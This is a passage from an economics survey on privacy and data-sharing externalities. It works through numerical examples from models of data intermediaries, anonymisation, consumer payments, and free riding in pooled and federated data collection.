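Leaving the service would spare a subscriber only the remaining 1 − ξ, so the monopolist has to compensate her only for that. In a simple version of the model where everyone subscribes, suppose it would be best to collect data up to a sensitivity of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The monopolist collects data up to 0.4/(1 − ξ), which is 0.8 if ξ is 0.5. Although there are no outsiders to harm in this case, subscribers accept too little compensation because of what they would suffer if they became outsiders.

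Inefficiency is more common here because the firm decides how much data to collect. Because data range widely in sensitivity, some will usually harm consumers slightly more than they benefit the firm, and the firm collects too much of these. It may also collect too little of the data that reveal nothing about others, because it already has so much data that do. A monopolist normally serves too few customers, but this one may serve too many, because each new subscriber makes it worse to be outside the service, which lets the firm charge other subscribers more.

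Choi and colleagues also examine an opt-in rule that requires consent for any data collected beyond the socially optimal amount. The firm can raise its price and offer an equal discount to people who consent. If everyone else accepts, each consumer does too, and the firm collects the same data and earns the same profit as it did without the rule.

Banning the discount helps because consumers then refuse to share the extra data unless sharing improves their own service by more than the privacy loss they would avoid by refusing. But if ξ is close to 1, refusing avoids almost no privacy loss, so even a slight improvement is enough for them to consent. Choi and colleagues suggest an outright ban for data that reveal a lot about others and that the service does not really need.

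The paper also considers the opposite case, in which outsiders share the benefits of other people's data. Leaving then becomes more attractive, so the firm has to compensate subscribers more and no longer collects too much data.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that a person's loss is proportional to how accurately the platform predicts her. They show that their results also hold when they measure accuracy by mutual information, which does not require normal distributions, but they still assume that greater accuracy always harms her.

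A single *v* cannot always describe a person's losses if the harm comes through prices. In an example from Sun, a customer values an insurance policy at either 3 or 1. The insurer charges 3 if it thinks the chance of the higher value is above one third, and otherwise charges 1. Suppose other people's data raise its estimate of that chance for Ann from 0.30 to 0.35. Her price rises from 1 to 3, and if the policy is worth 3 to her, she loses 2. A further rise to 0.90 would cost her nothing more, while a fall from 0.35 to 0.30 would bring her price back down to 1.

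Chen and Ke, in an early draft, also trace the harm to prices. Data from other consumers help a platform recommend products that suit Ann better, but also let sellers charge her more. When every consumer buys something, the higher price outweighs the better match. Refusing to share then becomes less attractive as others share, and the price of data falls as consumers' data become more correlated, as it does for Acemoglu and colleagues. When some consumers buy nothing, the seller charges a fixed price to people who have not shared their data, and Ann gains from the better match, so other people's sharing does not make refusal worse and push down the price of data.

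Counting the platform's profit as a gain to society is also questionable. If Ann and Ben both have a *v* of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.8, they sell for 0.248 each and lose 0.576 between them, while the platform gains 0.695. Total surplus rises by 0.119, so the sale is efficient, but by the consumer standard it is a mistake. Acemoglu and colleagues explicitly assume that the platform's revenue does not come at the expense of other businesses. If half of that revenue did, the same sale would lower total surplus by 0.476. This would strengthen their finding of inefficiency, and many of the markets they class as efficient would be inefficient too.

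The assumption that the platform knows each person's *v* works in the opposite direction. A real platform does not know it. Suppose it knows only that Ann's *v* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, and that her type is unrelated to anyone else's. If it offers more, she is more likely to accept, but it also pays more in the cases where she would have accepted less. Its best offer is 0.25, which she accepts only if her *v* is at most 0.5, although a sale would raise total surplus for any *v* up to 1. Acemoglu and colleagues show that their inefficiency results carry over to unknown values, with a higher "virtual" value in place of *v*. But a platform that doesn't know *v* will also miss some sales that would raise total surplus, so the market can produce too little sharing as well as too much.

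### When better inference drives people away

In every example so far with a negative spillover, people have become more willing to sell their data when others share more. Miklos-Thal, Goldfarb and colleagues (2023) find in *Digital Hermits* that more sharing by others can also lead some people to withhold all their data.

Each user in their model has data that is harmless in itself, such as her favourite flower, and sensitive data, such as her sexual orientation. She can share nothing, only the harmless data, or both. Users arrive one after another, and the firm learns how the two kinds of data are related from those who share both. It can then infer more and more about the sensitive trait of a later user who shares only the harmless data.

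Let *L* be the share of her sensitive information that the harmless data reveal. If the firm pays 1 for the harmless data and another 0.75 for the sensitive data, a user gets 1 − vL for sharing only the harmless data, 1.75 − v for sharing both, and 0 for sharing nothing. With values of *v* spread evenly between 0 and 6, users divide as follows:

| *L* | Share everything | Share only harmless data | Share nothing |
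|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 16.7% | 50% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 8.3% | 66.7% |

People no longer choose to share some data and withhold the rest. Those who care little about privacy see no point in withholding what the firm can guess anyway, as in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues. People who care a lot about privacy stop sharing even harmless details, such as their favourite flower.

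Higher payments do not bring these users back. When the firm sets prices to maximise its immediate profit, its payment for a full set of data rises from 0.5 to 1 as *L* goes from 0 to 0.25, yet the proportion of users who share nothing rises from zero to 58%. A firm that looks further ahead will pay less for sensitive data early on, to slow its own learning and keep later users' data from becoming so expensive.

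The two models differ on the price of data because in one, Ben's data can partly replace Ann's, whereas in *Digital Hermits*, earlier users' data only complement a later user's, by helping the firm interpret what she shares. Refusing to share therefore still protects her completely, and as the firm gets better at interpreting data, she wants a higher price for her harmless data. Which model fits better depends on whether a firm can make its prediction without any data from the person herself, as it can with relatives' DNA or friends' address books.

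The spillover can then lead to too little sharing. If *L* is 0.25, the harmless data of a user with a *v* of 3 would bring the firm 1.25 (1 for the harmless trait and 0.25 for what it could infer about the sensitive one) and cost her 0.75, so sharing it would raise total surplus by 0.5. But the firm cannot tell her apart from users who would accept less, and it offers only 0.625. She refuses, although she would have shared the same data for nothing before the firm learned from earlier users what such data reveals.

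## When the data are sold to a firm that sets prices

Acemoglu and colleagues take each person's value of privacy as given. Bergemann and colleagues instead derive what consumers lose when a seller learns how much they would pay. Their model also includes a benefit that Acemoglu and colleagues leave out, since consumers can learn about their own tastes from one another's data.

In their model, a *data intermediary* is a business that obtains data from consumers and sells the data, or access based on them, to other firms. Nielsen, a market research company, pays people for access to their browsing and purchasing data. Large platforms more often offer users free services in exchange for their data, and sell advertisers targeted access rather than the data themselves.

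The model runs in four steps:

1. The intermediary offers each consumer a payment for her data, and all consumers accept or refuse at the same time.
2. The intermediary offers the data to a producer for a fee, and decides what to pass on to consumers.
3. Each consumer gets an imperfect signal of how much she would pay for the product. If she accepted, the intermediary gets it too and passes it on.
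4. The producer sets its prices, and consumers decide how much to buy.

Consumers decide about their data before they see their signals, so the producer learns nothing about a person's taste from a refusal. The intermediary cannot promise to keep data from the producer, and consumers know this.

### What better data do to purchases and prices

A consumer who buys *q* units at price *p* gets a surplus of wq − pq − q²/2, where *w* is her willingness to pay. She therefore buys w − p units. Suppose that *w* is equally likely to be 9 or 11, so its variance is 1, and that production costs nothing. The averages are then:

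| Who knows *w* | Price | Units bought | Consumer's surplus | Producer's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| The consumer | 5 | 4 or 6 | 13 | 25 | 38 |
| Both | 4.5 or 5.5 | 4.5 or 5.5 | 12.625 | 25.25 | 37.875 |

The consumer gains 0.5 from learning her own taste, because she can buy more if she likes the product and less if she doesn't. If the producer learns it too, it charges more to people who like the product and less to people who don't. This lowers her surplus by 0.375 and raises the producer's profit by only 0.25. The average price and the average quantity stay at 5, but some units move from people who value them more to people who value them less.

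Let *G* be the share of the variance in willingness to pay that a set of data explains. Since the variance is 1, *G* is the same as leaked information. It is 1 in the last row of the table, and the gains and losses shrink in proportion when the data explain less. If everyone shares and the intermediary passes all the data to everyone, the changes per consumer are:

- consumer surplus: ½(G(all) − G(own)) − ⅜G(all)
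- producer's profit, before the fee: ¼G(all)
- total surplus: ½(G(all) − G(own)) − ⅛G(all)

G(own) is what a consumer learns from her own signal alone, and G(all) is what everyone's signals together reveal about her. The ½ term is her gain from learning, and the ⅜ term is her loss from the producer using better information to set prices.

Leaving aside what consumers learn from the data, a consumer loses 3/8 for every 1/4 that the producer gains. Her value of privacy is therefore 1.5, the same as we assumed for Ann and Ben. Giving this producer data lowers total surplus unless what consumers learn makes up for the loss. The best arrangement is to share all the data among consumers and give the producer none, as in the middle row of the table. The intermediary does not choose it because its revenue comes from the producer.

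### What the intermediary pays and earns

The intermediary passes all its data to the producer and to every consumer, including those who refused to share. Sharing the data with consumers raises the fee that the producer will pay. If the producer knew more than its customers, they would read its prices as hints about how much they would like the product, and it would have to distort its prices to influence what they inferred. Bergemann and colleagues compare a consumer who refuses to share to someone who searches a platform for the same content without logging in.

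Refusing therefore does not reduce what a consumer learns. It only keeps her own signal from the producer, so the intermediary has to compensate her only for what that signal adds to the producer's knowledge:

payment = ⅜(G(all) − G(others)).

Here G(others) is what other people's data alone reveal about her. The data externality on her is

½(G(all) − G(own)) − ⅜G(others).

As in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the payment leaves the consumer exactly as well off as if she had refused, so her only net gain or loss is the data externality. Here it can be positive, because she also learns from other people's data. The formula shows that the externality can have either sign, although Sun describes it as always having the same sign in this model.

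The producer is willing to pay its full gain, ¼G(all) per consumer. After paying the consumer, the intermediary keeps

¼G(all) − ⅜(G(all) − G(others)) = ⅛(3G(others) − G(all)).

The sale makes a profit only if the others' data explain at least a third of what all the data explain. This condition does not depend on G(own), which determines how much consumers have left to learn and so whether sharing is good for society. A harmful sale can therefore be profitable, and a beneficial one can lose money.

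### Ten consumers with the same taste

Suppose ten consumers have the same taste, and each signal has an independent, normally distributed error with variance *s*. Then *n* signals explain n/(n + s) of the variance in taste.

With an error variance of 0.1, consumers already know their taste well. One signal explains 0.909, nine explain 0.989 and ten explain 0.990. Each consumer gains about 0.04 from learning and loses about 0.37 through prices. The intermediary pays her about 0.0004, because the producer could learn almost everything from the other nine. These are the results per consumer, along with those for less precise signals:

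| Error variance | Consumer's change before payment | Payment to her | Producer's gain before the fee | Change in total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.331 | 0.0004 | 0.248 | −0.083 |
| 1 | −0.136 | 0.003 | 0.227 | 0.091 |
| 9 | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.132 | 0.147 |

The intermediary makes a profit in every row. With ten consumers, sharing raises total surplus once the error variance exceeds about 0.38, but it raises consumer surplus only once the variance exceeds 5. Between these values, as in the second row, the sale makes consumers worse off even though it raises total surplus.

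Even in the second row, the market raises total surplus by 0.091 per consumer, less than half the 0.205 that sharing the data among consumers alone would add.

An intermediary that could make binding promises might instead sell the data back to consumers. If it gave nothing to those who refused, each consumer would pay up to her gain from learning. In the first row that gain is 0.04, far less than the 0.247 the intermediary keeps by selling to the producer. In the second row the gain is 0.205, against 0.224 from selling to the producer. Selling to consumers would earn more only in the last row, where they know little about their tastes (0.213 against 0.122). Bergemann and colleagues do not work out the best contract for such an intermediary, but they note that its profit from the socially best policy falls to zero when consumers share a taste and know it almost perfectly.

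### When beneficial sharing does not pay

Now suppose the ten consumers have unrelated tastes but a common error, as in the other data structure described earlier. Bergemann and colleagues give the example of people who value a new therapy differently but have all had the same health shock.

If the common error has a variance of 1, a consumer's own signal explains 0.5 of the variance in her taste, and all ten signals together explain 0.909. These numbers match the second row of the last table, so sharing again raises total surplus by 0.091 per consumer. But the producer learns nothing about a consumer from the other nine signals unless it also has hers. The intermediary would have to pay her 0.341, while the producer would pay only 0.227, so no sale takes place.

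If the variance of the common error is 9, sharing would raise consumer surplus by 0.063 per person and total surplus by 0.288, but it would still be unprofitable for the intermediary. The intermediary cannot charge consumers for what they learn, because a consumer who refused to share would still learn it from the others' data. It also has to compensate consumers in full for the higher prices that their own data make possible.

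### Why the intermediary removes names

So far the producer has known which signal belongs to which consumer, and could set a separate price for each. The intermediary earns more if it removes the names. The producer can then estimate the average willingness to pay, but it has to charge all participating consumers the same price. That price still rises and falls with overall demand.

Removing names raises the intermediary's profit because the producer then learns less about each consumer. A consumer wants 3/8 for each unit the producer learns about her, but the producer pays only 1/4, so the intermediary saves more in payments to consumers than it loses in fees. Consumers learn as much as before, since each still knows which signal is her own. Anonymity does not help a consumer who refuses to share her data. The producer has to guess her taste from the others' signals, and because consumers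 are statistically alike, knowing the others' names would not improve the guess.

For example, suppose ten consumers know their own tastes exactly and any two tastes have a correlation of 0.5. The amounts per consumer are:

| | With names | Without names |
|---|---|---|
| Producer's fee | 0.250 | 0.138 |
| Payment to the consumer | 0.206 | 0.038 |
| Intermediary's profit | 0.044 | 0.100 |
| Consumer's final result | −0.169 | −0.169 |
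| Change in total surplus | −0.125 | −0.069 |

Anonymity reduces the loss to society, but the intermediary keeps the whole improvement. Consumers face less harmful prices and receive correspondingly smaller payments.

Removing names from the data can also make a beneficial sale almost, but not quite, profitable. In the common-error example with a variance of 1, sharing without names would raise total surplus by about 0.203 per consumer, nearly the maximum. But the intermediary would lose about 0.001 per consumer, so it would not trade.

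Noise can serve the same purpose as anonymity. An intermediary can add the same random amount to everyone's data, which makes one person's signal less useful once the producer has the others. When two consumers know their tastes exactly, selling anonymous data is profitable only if the correlation exceeds 0.5, but added noise lowers that threshold to about 0.41. These consumers have nothing to learn from each other, so the noise, which looks like a privacy protection, can enable a sale that harms them.

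Bergemann and colleagues suggest that this explains why personalised prices are less common than many people expected. Nielsen sells data aggregated by local market, and merchants on Amazon rarely set prices for individuals, although their prices vary a lot by place and over time. More recently, the US Federal Trade Commission has proposed warning companies that failing to disclose their use of personal data in pricing could be illegal (Hong, 2026, *FTC moves to make retailers disclose use of ‘personalized pricing’*).

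The model also allows prices to differ between groups. If groups of consumers have different demand, for instance because they live in different places, the intermediary removes names within each group but, in a large enough market, still tells the producer which group each consumer belongs to. Group pricing can lower total surplus compared with a single price, so the intermediary's choice is no longer reliably efficient once consumers differ in ways it can observe.

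### When the producer's knowledge is useful

The intermediary's preference for anonymity depends on how the producer uses the data. Bergemann and colleagues show that, when consumers are statistically alike, the intermediary removes names if and only if doing so raises total surplus.

Suppose the producer can also tailor the product to each buyer. Data on which version a consumer likes then create value, while data on how much she would pay mainly let the producer charge her more. If the gains from trade are large enough, the intermediary tells the producer each consumer's tastes but anonymises the data on willingness to pay. The producer then personalises its recommendations but charges everyone the same price.

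Personalized pricing can itself raise total surplus when customers buy either one unit or none. Suppose a product costs nothing to make, and 40% of customers value it at 3 while the rest value it at 1. Like the insurer in the earlier example, a seller without data charges 3, so 60% of customers go without. If the seller knew each customer's value, it would charge that amount and everyone would buy. Total surplus would rise from 1.2 to 1.8 per customer, although customers would have no surplus in either case. An intermediary would sell named data to this seller.

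Gu (2024), in *Data Trade and Consumer Privacy*, reaches a similar conclusion for a service that learns consumers' tastes in one market and sells the data in another, such as a music service that sells to a headphone maker. Banning the sale can lower total surplus, because without the data the headphone maker sets a price that shuts some customers out. Unlike the intermediary above, Gu's can commit to a privacy policy. When consumers care little about how well the service matches their tastes, it sells only part of its data, or none, because they would have too little reason to reveal their tastes if it sold everything.

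The figures 3/8 and 1/4 therefore apply only to a single seller whose customers vary how much they buy. Sun finds that the externality on similar customers shrinks as sellers compete more and disappears under perfect competition, because prices then no longer depend on what sellers believe about their customers.

### Why larger datasets cost so little

The intermediary's position improves as the market grows. Take consumers who know their own tastes exactly, with a correlation of 0.5 as before. The totals for the whole market are:

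| Consumers | Producer's fee, without names | All payments to consumers, without names | Producer's fee, with names | All payments to consumers, with names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.375 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 0.375 | 25 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 125.1 | 0.375 | 250 | 187.7 |

If the data don't include names, the intermediary pays the same total for a thousand people's data as for ten people's. Each person's effect on the estimated average shrinks in proportion to the number of people, so when there are a hundred times as many people, each receives a hundredth as much. The fee the producer pays the intermediary keeps growing with the number of people because the producer uses the estimate to set the price for every customer.

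The total payment stays constant as consumers are added only when the correlation is 0.5. At 0.8 it falls from 0.375 for one consumer to 0.156 for ten, so a larger dataset costs less than a smaller one. At 0.2 it rises, but never above 0.6. Bergemann and colleagues prove that when consumers' errors are independent, the total payment never exceeds 9/8 times the combined variance of the individual parts of tastes and errors.

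When the data include names, each consumer can sell information about the part of her taste that is unique to her, which nobody else can provide. Her payment therefore never falls to zero, and total payments grow with the market.

Anonymity also lets the intermediary profit from any positive correlation between consumers' tastes, however small, as long as there are enough consumers. As the number of consumers grows, the intermediary's profit per person approaches what it would be if the data cost nothing.

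### Paying people one at a time

These payments, like the results for Ann and Ben, depend on each consumer expecting everyone else to share. An intermediary can avoid relying on that expectation with a *divide-and-conquer* scheme, in which it approaches consumers one at a time and makes each offer conditional on all previous consumers having accepted.

The data buyer pays the first consumer enough to cover her loss even if nobody else shares. It pays the second enough to cover the loss from what her data add to the first consumer's, and so on. Since later sharing only reduces what a person's own data add, each consumer accepts no matter what she expects later consumers to do, and refusing together is no longer an equilibrium.

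In the last example, the first consumer receives 0.375, the second receives half as much, the third a third as much, and the thousandth 0.000375. These payments total 1.1 for ten consumers and 2.8 for a thousand, instead of 0.375. They take up most of the profit in a market of ten, where the producer pays only 1.4, but very little of it in a market of a thousand, where the producer pays 125. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the total grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of consumers, so its effect on profit per person approaches zero as the market grows.

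The scheme also works in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues. For the 100 people with identical tastes and a *v* of 1.5, it would raise the platform's total payment from 0.015 to about 1.49, for information worth 99. With only Ann and Ben, the platform would pay 1.163 for information worth 1.190, and would do better to buy from Ann alone. Doubts about which equilibrium people will reach therefore matter much less in large markets than in small ones.

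The scheme requires very unequal payments. As with Ann and Ben, the data would be too expensive for an intermediary that had to offer everyone the same price and could not count on people expecting others to share. In the market of a thousand, it would have to pay each person 0.375, three times what the producer would pay. *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) studies the general case of a buyer that can neither steer people to the equilibrium it prefers nor offer them different contracts.

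People also need to know what others have been offered. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) finds that divide-and-conquer offers can arise when offers are public, but not when offers are private and a person who receives an unexpected one keeps the same beliefs about what others were offered. A platform that publicly announces a large bonus for its first users could therefore use the scheme, but one that negotiates privately with each user might not be able to.

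## Substitutable and complementary data, and when too few people share

The data intermediary bought harmful data for almost nothing when consumers had a common taste, but could not afford beneficial data when they had a common error. The outcome depended on whether other people's data could replace a person's own. Ichihashi isolates this effect by holding the total information in consumers' data fixed and varying only how it is distributed among them.

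In the model, a firm offers each consumer a price for her data, and all consumers accept or refuse at the same time, without seeing one another's offers. The price can be negative, in which case the consumer pays the firm to use her data, perhaps as a fee for a personalised service. Consumers care about money and what the firm ultimately learns, but not about whose data it learns from. Their data are *perfectly substitutable* if the firm would lose no information by leaving out any one person's data, and *perfectly complementary* if it would lose all of it.

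### Who gets the surplus

Suppose the complete data of ten consumers are worth 10 to the firm. The firm's use of the data either harms each consumer by 0.6 or benefits her by 0.6.

| Effect on each consumer | Perfectly substitutable data | Perfectly complementary data |
|---|---|---|
| Loses 0.6 | The price is zero. Consumers lose 6 and the firm gains 10. | The firm pays each consumer 0.6. Consumers end with 0 and the firm gains 4. |
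| Gains 0.6 | The price is zero. Consumers gain 6 and the firm gains 10. | Each consumer pays the firm 0.6. Consumers end with 0 and the firm gains 16. |

Total surplus is 4 in the top row and 16 in the bottom row. The distribution of the data decides only who gets it.

When the data are harmful and substitutable, a consumer who expects the other nine to sell has nothing left to protect, so she accepts a price of zero. The ten cannot avoid this by all refusing, because any one person's data contain all the information. The firm could pay one of them 0.6, and the rest would then have no reason to refuse. With complementary data, each consumer can keep the firm from learning anything by refusing to sell, so the firm has to compensate every one of them in full.

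The same power to block the firm hurts consumers when the data benefit them. With complementary data, a consumer who refuses to share loses the benefit, so the firm can charge her its full value. With substitutable data, she would get the benefit even if she refused, so she will not pay for it. Ichihashi proves that for harmful data, no distribution is worse for consumers than the substitutable one or better for them than the complementary one, and that the ranking is reversed for beneficial data.

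Most firms learn some things that help their customers and some that hurt them. If the two kinds of information are independent, customers do best when the helpful kind is substitutable and the harmful kind is complementary. For example, a shopper is better off if the shop can learn which sizes fit people like her from any one person's data, but needs everyone's data to work out what she would pay.

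The top right cell assumes that the data are worth more to the firm than consumers lose by sharing them. If each consumer lost 1.2 instead, buying from all ten would cost 12 for data worth 10. But a consumer who expected the others to refuse would know that her data alone reveal nothing and would sell for a penny, so the firm could buy everything for ten pennies. Consumers who foresaw this would each want 1.2 again, so there is no equilibrium if an unexpected offer leaves their beliefs about the other offers unchanged. Ichihashi shows that the firm can end up collecting nothing if consumers are more suspicious, for example if each takes an unexpected offer as a sign that the firm is buying from the others too.

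### Data that reveal nothing until combined

Ichihashi gives an example of perfectly complementary data. A platform wants to know whether a seller's product suits a buyer. The product is equally likely to be one of two styles, and the buyer is equally likely to prefer either. If the platform knows only the style or only the buyer's taste, the chance of a match is still one half. If it knows both, it knows for certain whether the product suits the buyer.

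Suppose a match is worth 4 to the buyer and 4 to the seller, and the platform brings them together only if it knows that they match. They decide whether to let the platform use their data before anyone knows whether they match, so each has an expected gain of 2. The platform can charge each 2 for using their data, because either could prevent a match by refusing.

Any information can be split this way. With two people, one holds the encrypted information and the other holds the key. For larger groups, Ichihashi uses secret sharing, a cryptographic method that divides a message into pieces that reveal nothing unless all of them are present.

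### A firm that chooses what to collect

So far, the firm has had to take as given which data each consumer holds. Ichihashi also considers a firm that can request any information from anyone. This firm collects at least the efficient amount, and consumers are never better off than with no data collection.

Suppose an insurer with a little information about its customers would use it to raise prices, costing each of them 1. With full information, it would design a better policy, worth 2 to each. The insurer can request data so that if any one customer refuses, the others' data reveal only enough for it to raise prices. If the others share, a customer ends with −1 by refusing and 2 by sharing, so she will pay up to 3 to share. Everyone pays 3 and ends with −1, worse than the 0 they would have had without data collection, even though the collection raised total surplus.

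Collecting more information gives the firm more ways to make refusal unpleasant, which lets it charge more or pay less, so it tends to collect too much. If no information could hurt a customer, her worst outcome after refusing would be 0, and she would end up where she started. The result assumes that the firm can obtain any information it likes. Ichihashi calls this assumption strong and treats the result as a benchmark.

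The distribution of data also matters when a seller uses the data to set prices. Suppose the product in the earlier example, worth either 3 or 1, now has the same value for every consumer, with a 40% chance of being 3. A seller without data still charges 3 and earns 1.2 per consumer on average, while consumers gain nothing.

Now suppose consumers' data contain one of two signals. The first occurs 10% of the time and shows that the product is worth 3. After the second, the probability that the product is worth 3 is one third, so the seller earns as much by charging 1 as by charging 3. Suppose it charges 1 in that case. On average, the seller still earns 1.2, while consumers now gain 0.6.

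A single consumer would keep none of this, because the seller could charge her 0.6 for using her data. If two or more consumers hold the same data, none of them needs to pay, and each keeps the 0.6. A regulator who wants to protect consumers therefore needs to know who else holds the same information and what a firm could learn from all the data together.

### When sharing costs something and pays nothing

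When data is beneficial and substitutable, everyone is willing to share it at a price of zero because sharing costs nothing. If sharing has even a small cost and the price cannot rise to cover it, not everyone will be willing to share.

Suppose 1,000 people have the same illness and would all benefit from a good estimate of how well a treatment works. If *n* of them share their records, the estimate has a variance of 1/*n*, and each of the 1,000 suffers a loss equal to that variance, whether or not she shared. Each person who shares loses a further 0.001 in time and privacy and receives no payment.

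The *n*th person to share lowers the variance by 1/(*n* − 1) − 1/*n*, which is 1/(*n*(*n* − 1)). She joins only if this is at least 0.001. The 32nd person gains 0.00101 and joins, but the 33rd would gain only 0.00095, so 32 people share.

| People already sharing | Gain to the next sharer | Gain to all 1,000 people from her record | Total loss, including the cost of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.00095 | 0.95 | 31.28 |
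| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 10.10 |
| 500 | 0.000004 | 0.004 | 2.50 |
| 999 | 0.000001 | 0.001001 | 2.00 |

To the group, the 33rd person's record would be worth almost a thousand times what she would lose by sharing it. Even the last person's record would be worth slightly more than the loss from sharing it, so the social optimum is for all 1,000 people to share.

The shortfall grows with the number of people who benefit. In a population of a million, the optimum would be about 31,600 people sharing, but still only 32 would share, because each person compares the same cost with the same private gain. Any 32 people could be the ones who share, and everyone would prefer that others do it.

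A sponsor who paid each sharer 0.001 would spend 1 in total and reduce the group's loss from about 31 to 1. But the sponsor could not recover the money by selling the estimate if everyone could use it for free. The intermediary in the common-error example had the same problem.

### Choosing how much to reveal

People can also choose to share less precise data. In *A Game-Theoretic Study on Non-Monetary Incentives in Data Analytics Projects* (Chessa, Grossklags and Loiseau, 2015), each person chooses how much random noise to add to her data before an analyst computes the population average. Adding less noise makes her contribution more precise but increases her loss from reduced privacy. Everyone also suffers a loss that rises with the variance of the estimate, which is 1 divided by the sum of the contributions' precisions.

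In equilibrium everyone contributes something, because sharing data with a little precision does almost no harm to privacy. But each person adds more noise as the group grows. If the harm to privacy rises with the square of precision, a group 1,000 times as large reduces the variance only tenfold, instead of the thousandfold it would if each person's precision stayed fixed. With 1,000 people, each would have to be ten times as precise to minimise the group's total loss.

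Chessa and colleagues suggest that the analyst reject data below a minimum precision. People must then either reveal more than they would like or have no influence on the estimate. If the minimum is not too high, they all prefer to reveal more. In the example with squared costs, the best such rule reduces the variance by about a fifth compared with free choice, whereas the group optimum for 1,000 people would reduce it by nine tenths.

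Letting people see who has signed up before they choose their precision can make matters worse, because someone who stays out expects the others to make up for her absence by adding less noise. With squared costs, no minimum, and no limit on how precise one person's data could be, only two people would sign up, however many the analyst invited. Precision is limited in reality, so more people would be needed, but the incentive to rely on others remains.

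*Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels* (Bassily, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) finds a much larger benefit from taking the choice of noise away from individuals. It uses *differential privacy*, a standard that limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any published result. The outcome is highly inefficient when participants choose their own noise. If a central designer instead sets one noise level for everyone but lets people opt out, the total loss and the accuracy of the estimate are both within a constant factor of the optimum.

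Bassily and colleagues conclude that the inefficiency comes from letting people choose their own noise level, not from letting them refuse to take part. But in their model only participants benefit from the estimate, which gives people a reason to join that they lack in the model of Chessa and colleagues, where the results are available to everyone. The conclusion therefore applies better to a members-only research consortium than to a public health study.

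### Who is missing

In these models, the noise is unrelated to the facts a person wants to hide, so a small sample makes the estimate imprecise but not biased. Opt-in data can also be biased. Suppose 20% of a population has a stigmatised illness. If 30% of people with the illness and 60% of everyone else share their records, the illness appears in 0.06/0.54, or about 11%, of the shared records.

More records in the same proportions would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong figure. A record from someone with the illness is worth more to the public than one from someone without it, so the number of people who share is a poor measure of how far sharing falls short of the optimum. If the analyst knows how much less often people with the illness share, she can correct for this by weighting their records more heavily, but with opt-in data she often knows nothing about those who refused.

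Including everyone automatically would remove this bias, but it can make people uncomfortable. Chessa and colleagues cite a review of surveys in which, in some contexts, most respondents were entirely uncomfortable with health research that lacked effective notice and consent. The surveys recorded stated attitudes, so we can't tell from them how many people would refuse if a researcher asked.

### Organisations that pool their data

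Free riding also arises among organisations, which often have to collect data before they can share them. In *federated learning*, several organisations train a machine-learning model on their combined data, usually without moving the data to one place. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, show that if everyone receives the same model regardless of what they contribute, only the participant with the lowest costs collects any data, and it collects the same amount as it would alone. If the task is too expensive for any participant alone, nobody collects anything, even when the group could easily afford it together.

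Karimireddy and colleagues propose giving each participant a model whose quality depends on how much data it contributes. A participant that contributes no more than it would have collected alone gets a model trained only on its own data. Each contribution beyond that improves its model by slightly more than the contribution costs. In equilibrium, everyone contributes enough to receive the full model.

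*Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 2026) analyses a newer proposal, a one-for-one exchange in which each pair of participants swaps as many data points as the one with fewer has collected. A participant that has collected less than the others receives an extra point from each of them for every extra point it collects.

To compare these rules, suppose 1,000 identical laboratories each lose 2/√*m* from errors when their model uses *m* data points, plus a millionth for each point they collect.

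| Rule | Points each laboratory collects | Points behind each model | Each laboratory's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.030 |
| Everyone gets all the data | 10 on average | 10,000 | 0.020 |
| Model quality tied to contribution | Almost 30,000 | Almost 30 million | 0.030 |
| One-for-one exchange | 1,000 | 1 million | 0.003 |

Free riding wastes most of the possible gain, but the laboratories are still better off than without sharing. Tying model quality to contribution ends the free riding but leaves them no better off than working alone, because the rule is designed to collect as much data as possible. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that the benefit then goes to the people who use the models, who would get safer cars in their self-driving example. For the laboratories, the rule would mean collecting about 30 times too much data.

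One-for-one exchange has an equilibrium with the lowest possible total loss in this example, but it also has others. The laboratories can settle on any equal number of points from 10 to 1,000 each, because a laboratory that collects more than the others gets nothing extra in return. Hakim and colleagues show that the equilibrium with the most data is best for every participant. An organiser can select it by asking participants for their costs and benefits, and participants have no reason to lie if the organiser can enforce the amounts it assigns. When participants differ, the result is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off, but it may not minimise the total loss.

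All of these rules treat all data points as equally useful. *One for One, or All for All* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2021) considers participants whose data differ in how much they help others. Each participant wants to reach a target accuracy while contributing as little data as possible.

Suppose a hospital treats every kind of patient, and each of 100 clinics treats only one kind. Each clinic can meet its target with one unit of its own data. A unit of the hospital's data is worth a tenth as much to each clinic, but it helps all of them, so ten units from the hospital would meet every clinic's target. But the hospital needs only one unit itself, so it would not collect ten. Each clinic therefore has to collect a unit of its own. Those 100 units are worth as much to the hospital as ten of its own, so it contributes nothing.

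The only equilibrium uses 100 units of data when ten would be enough. Blum and colleagues prove that with *k* participants, even the best equilibrium can require about √*k* times the optimal amount of data. The participant whose data are most useful contributes too little, so the group collects too much in total.

They also tested how easily a participant could reach its target while contributing less data. Four simulated participants trained a model to recognise handwritten letters, each aiming for 70% accuracy. Under a standard training method, a participant that used only a quarter of its data still had a 94% chance of reaching its target. Under a method that shifts the work to participants who have not yet reached theirs, the chance fell to 45%. The experiment measured the opportunity to free ride, not whether real organisations would take it.

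Some organisations do pool data on a large scale. Bassily and colleagues mention ENGAGE, a consortium of 24 research organisations that combined genomic data on more than 600,000 people. Unlike a public database, such a group can exclude anyone who contributes nothing.

### Better service and more hackers

The same data can have both helpful and harmful spillovers. *Digital Privacy* (Fainmesser, Galeotti and Momot, 2023) models people who decide how much to use an online service, which stores a fraction ξ of the data they generate. A user's data improve the service she receives, and her activity makes it more valuable to others, as on a social network. But a larger store of data attracts more hackers, who can harm every user.

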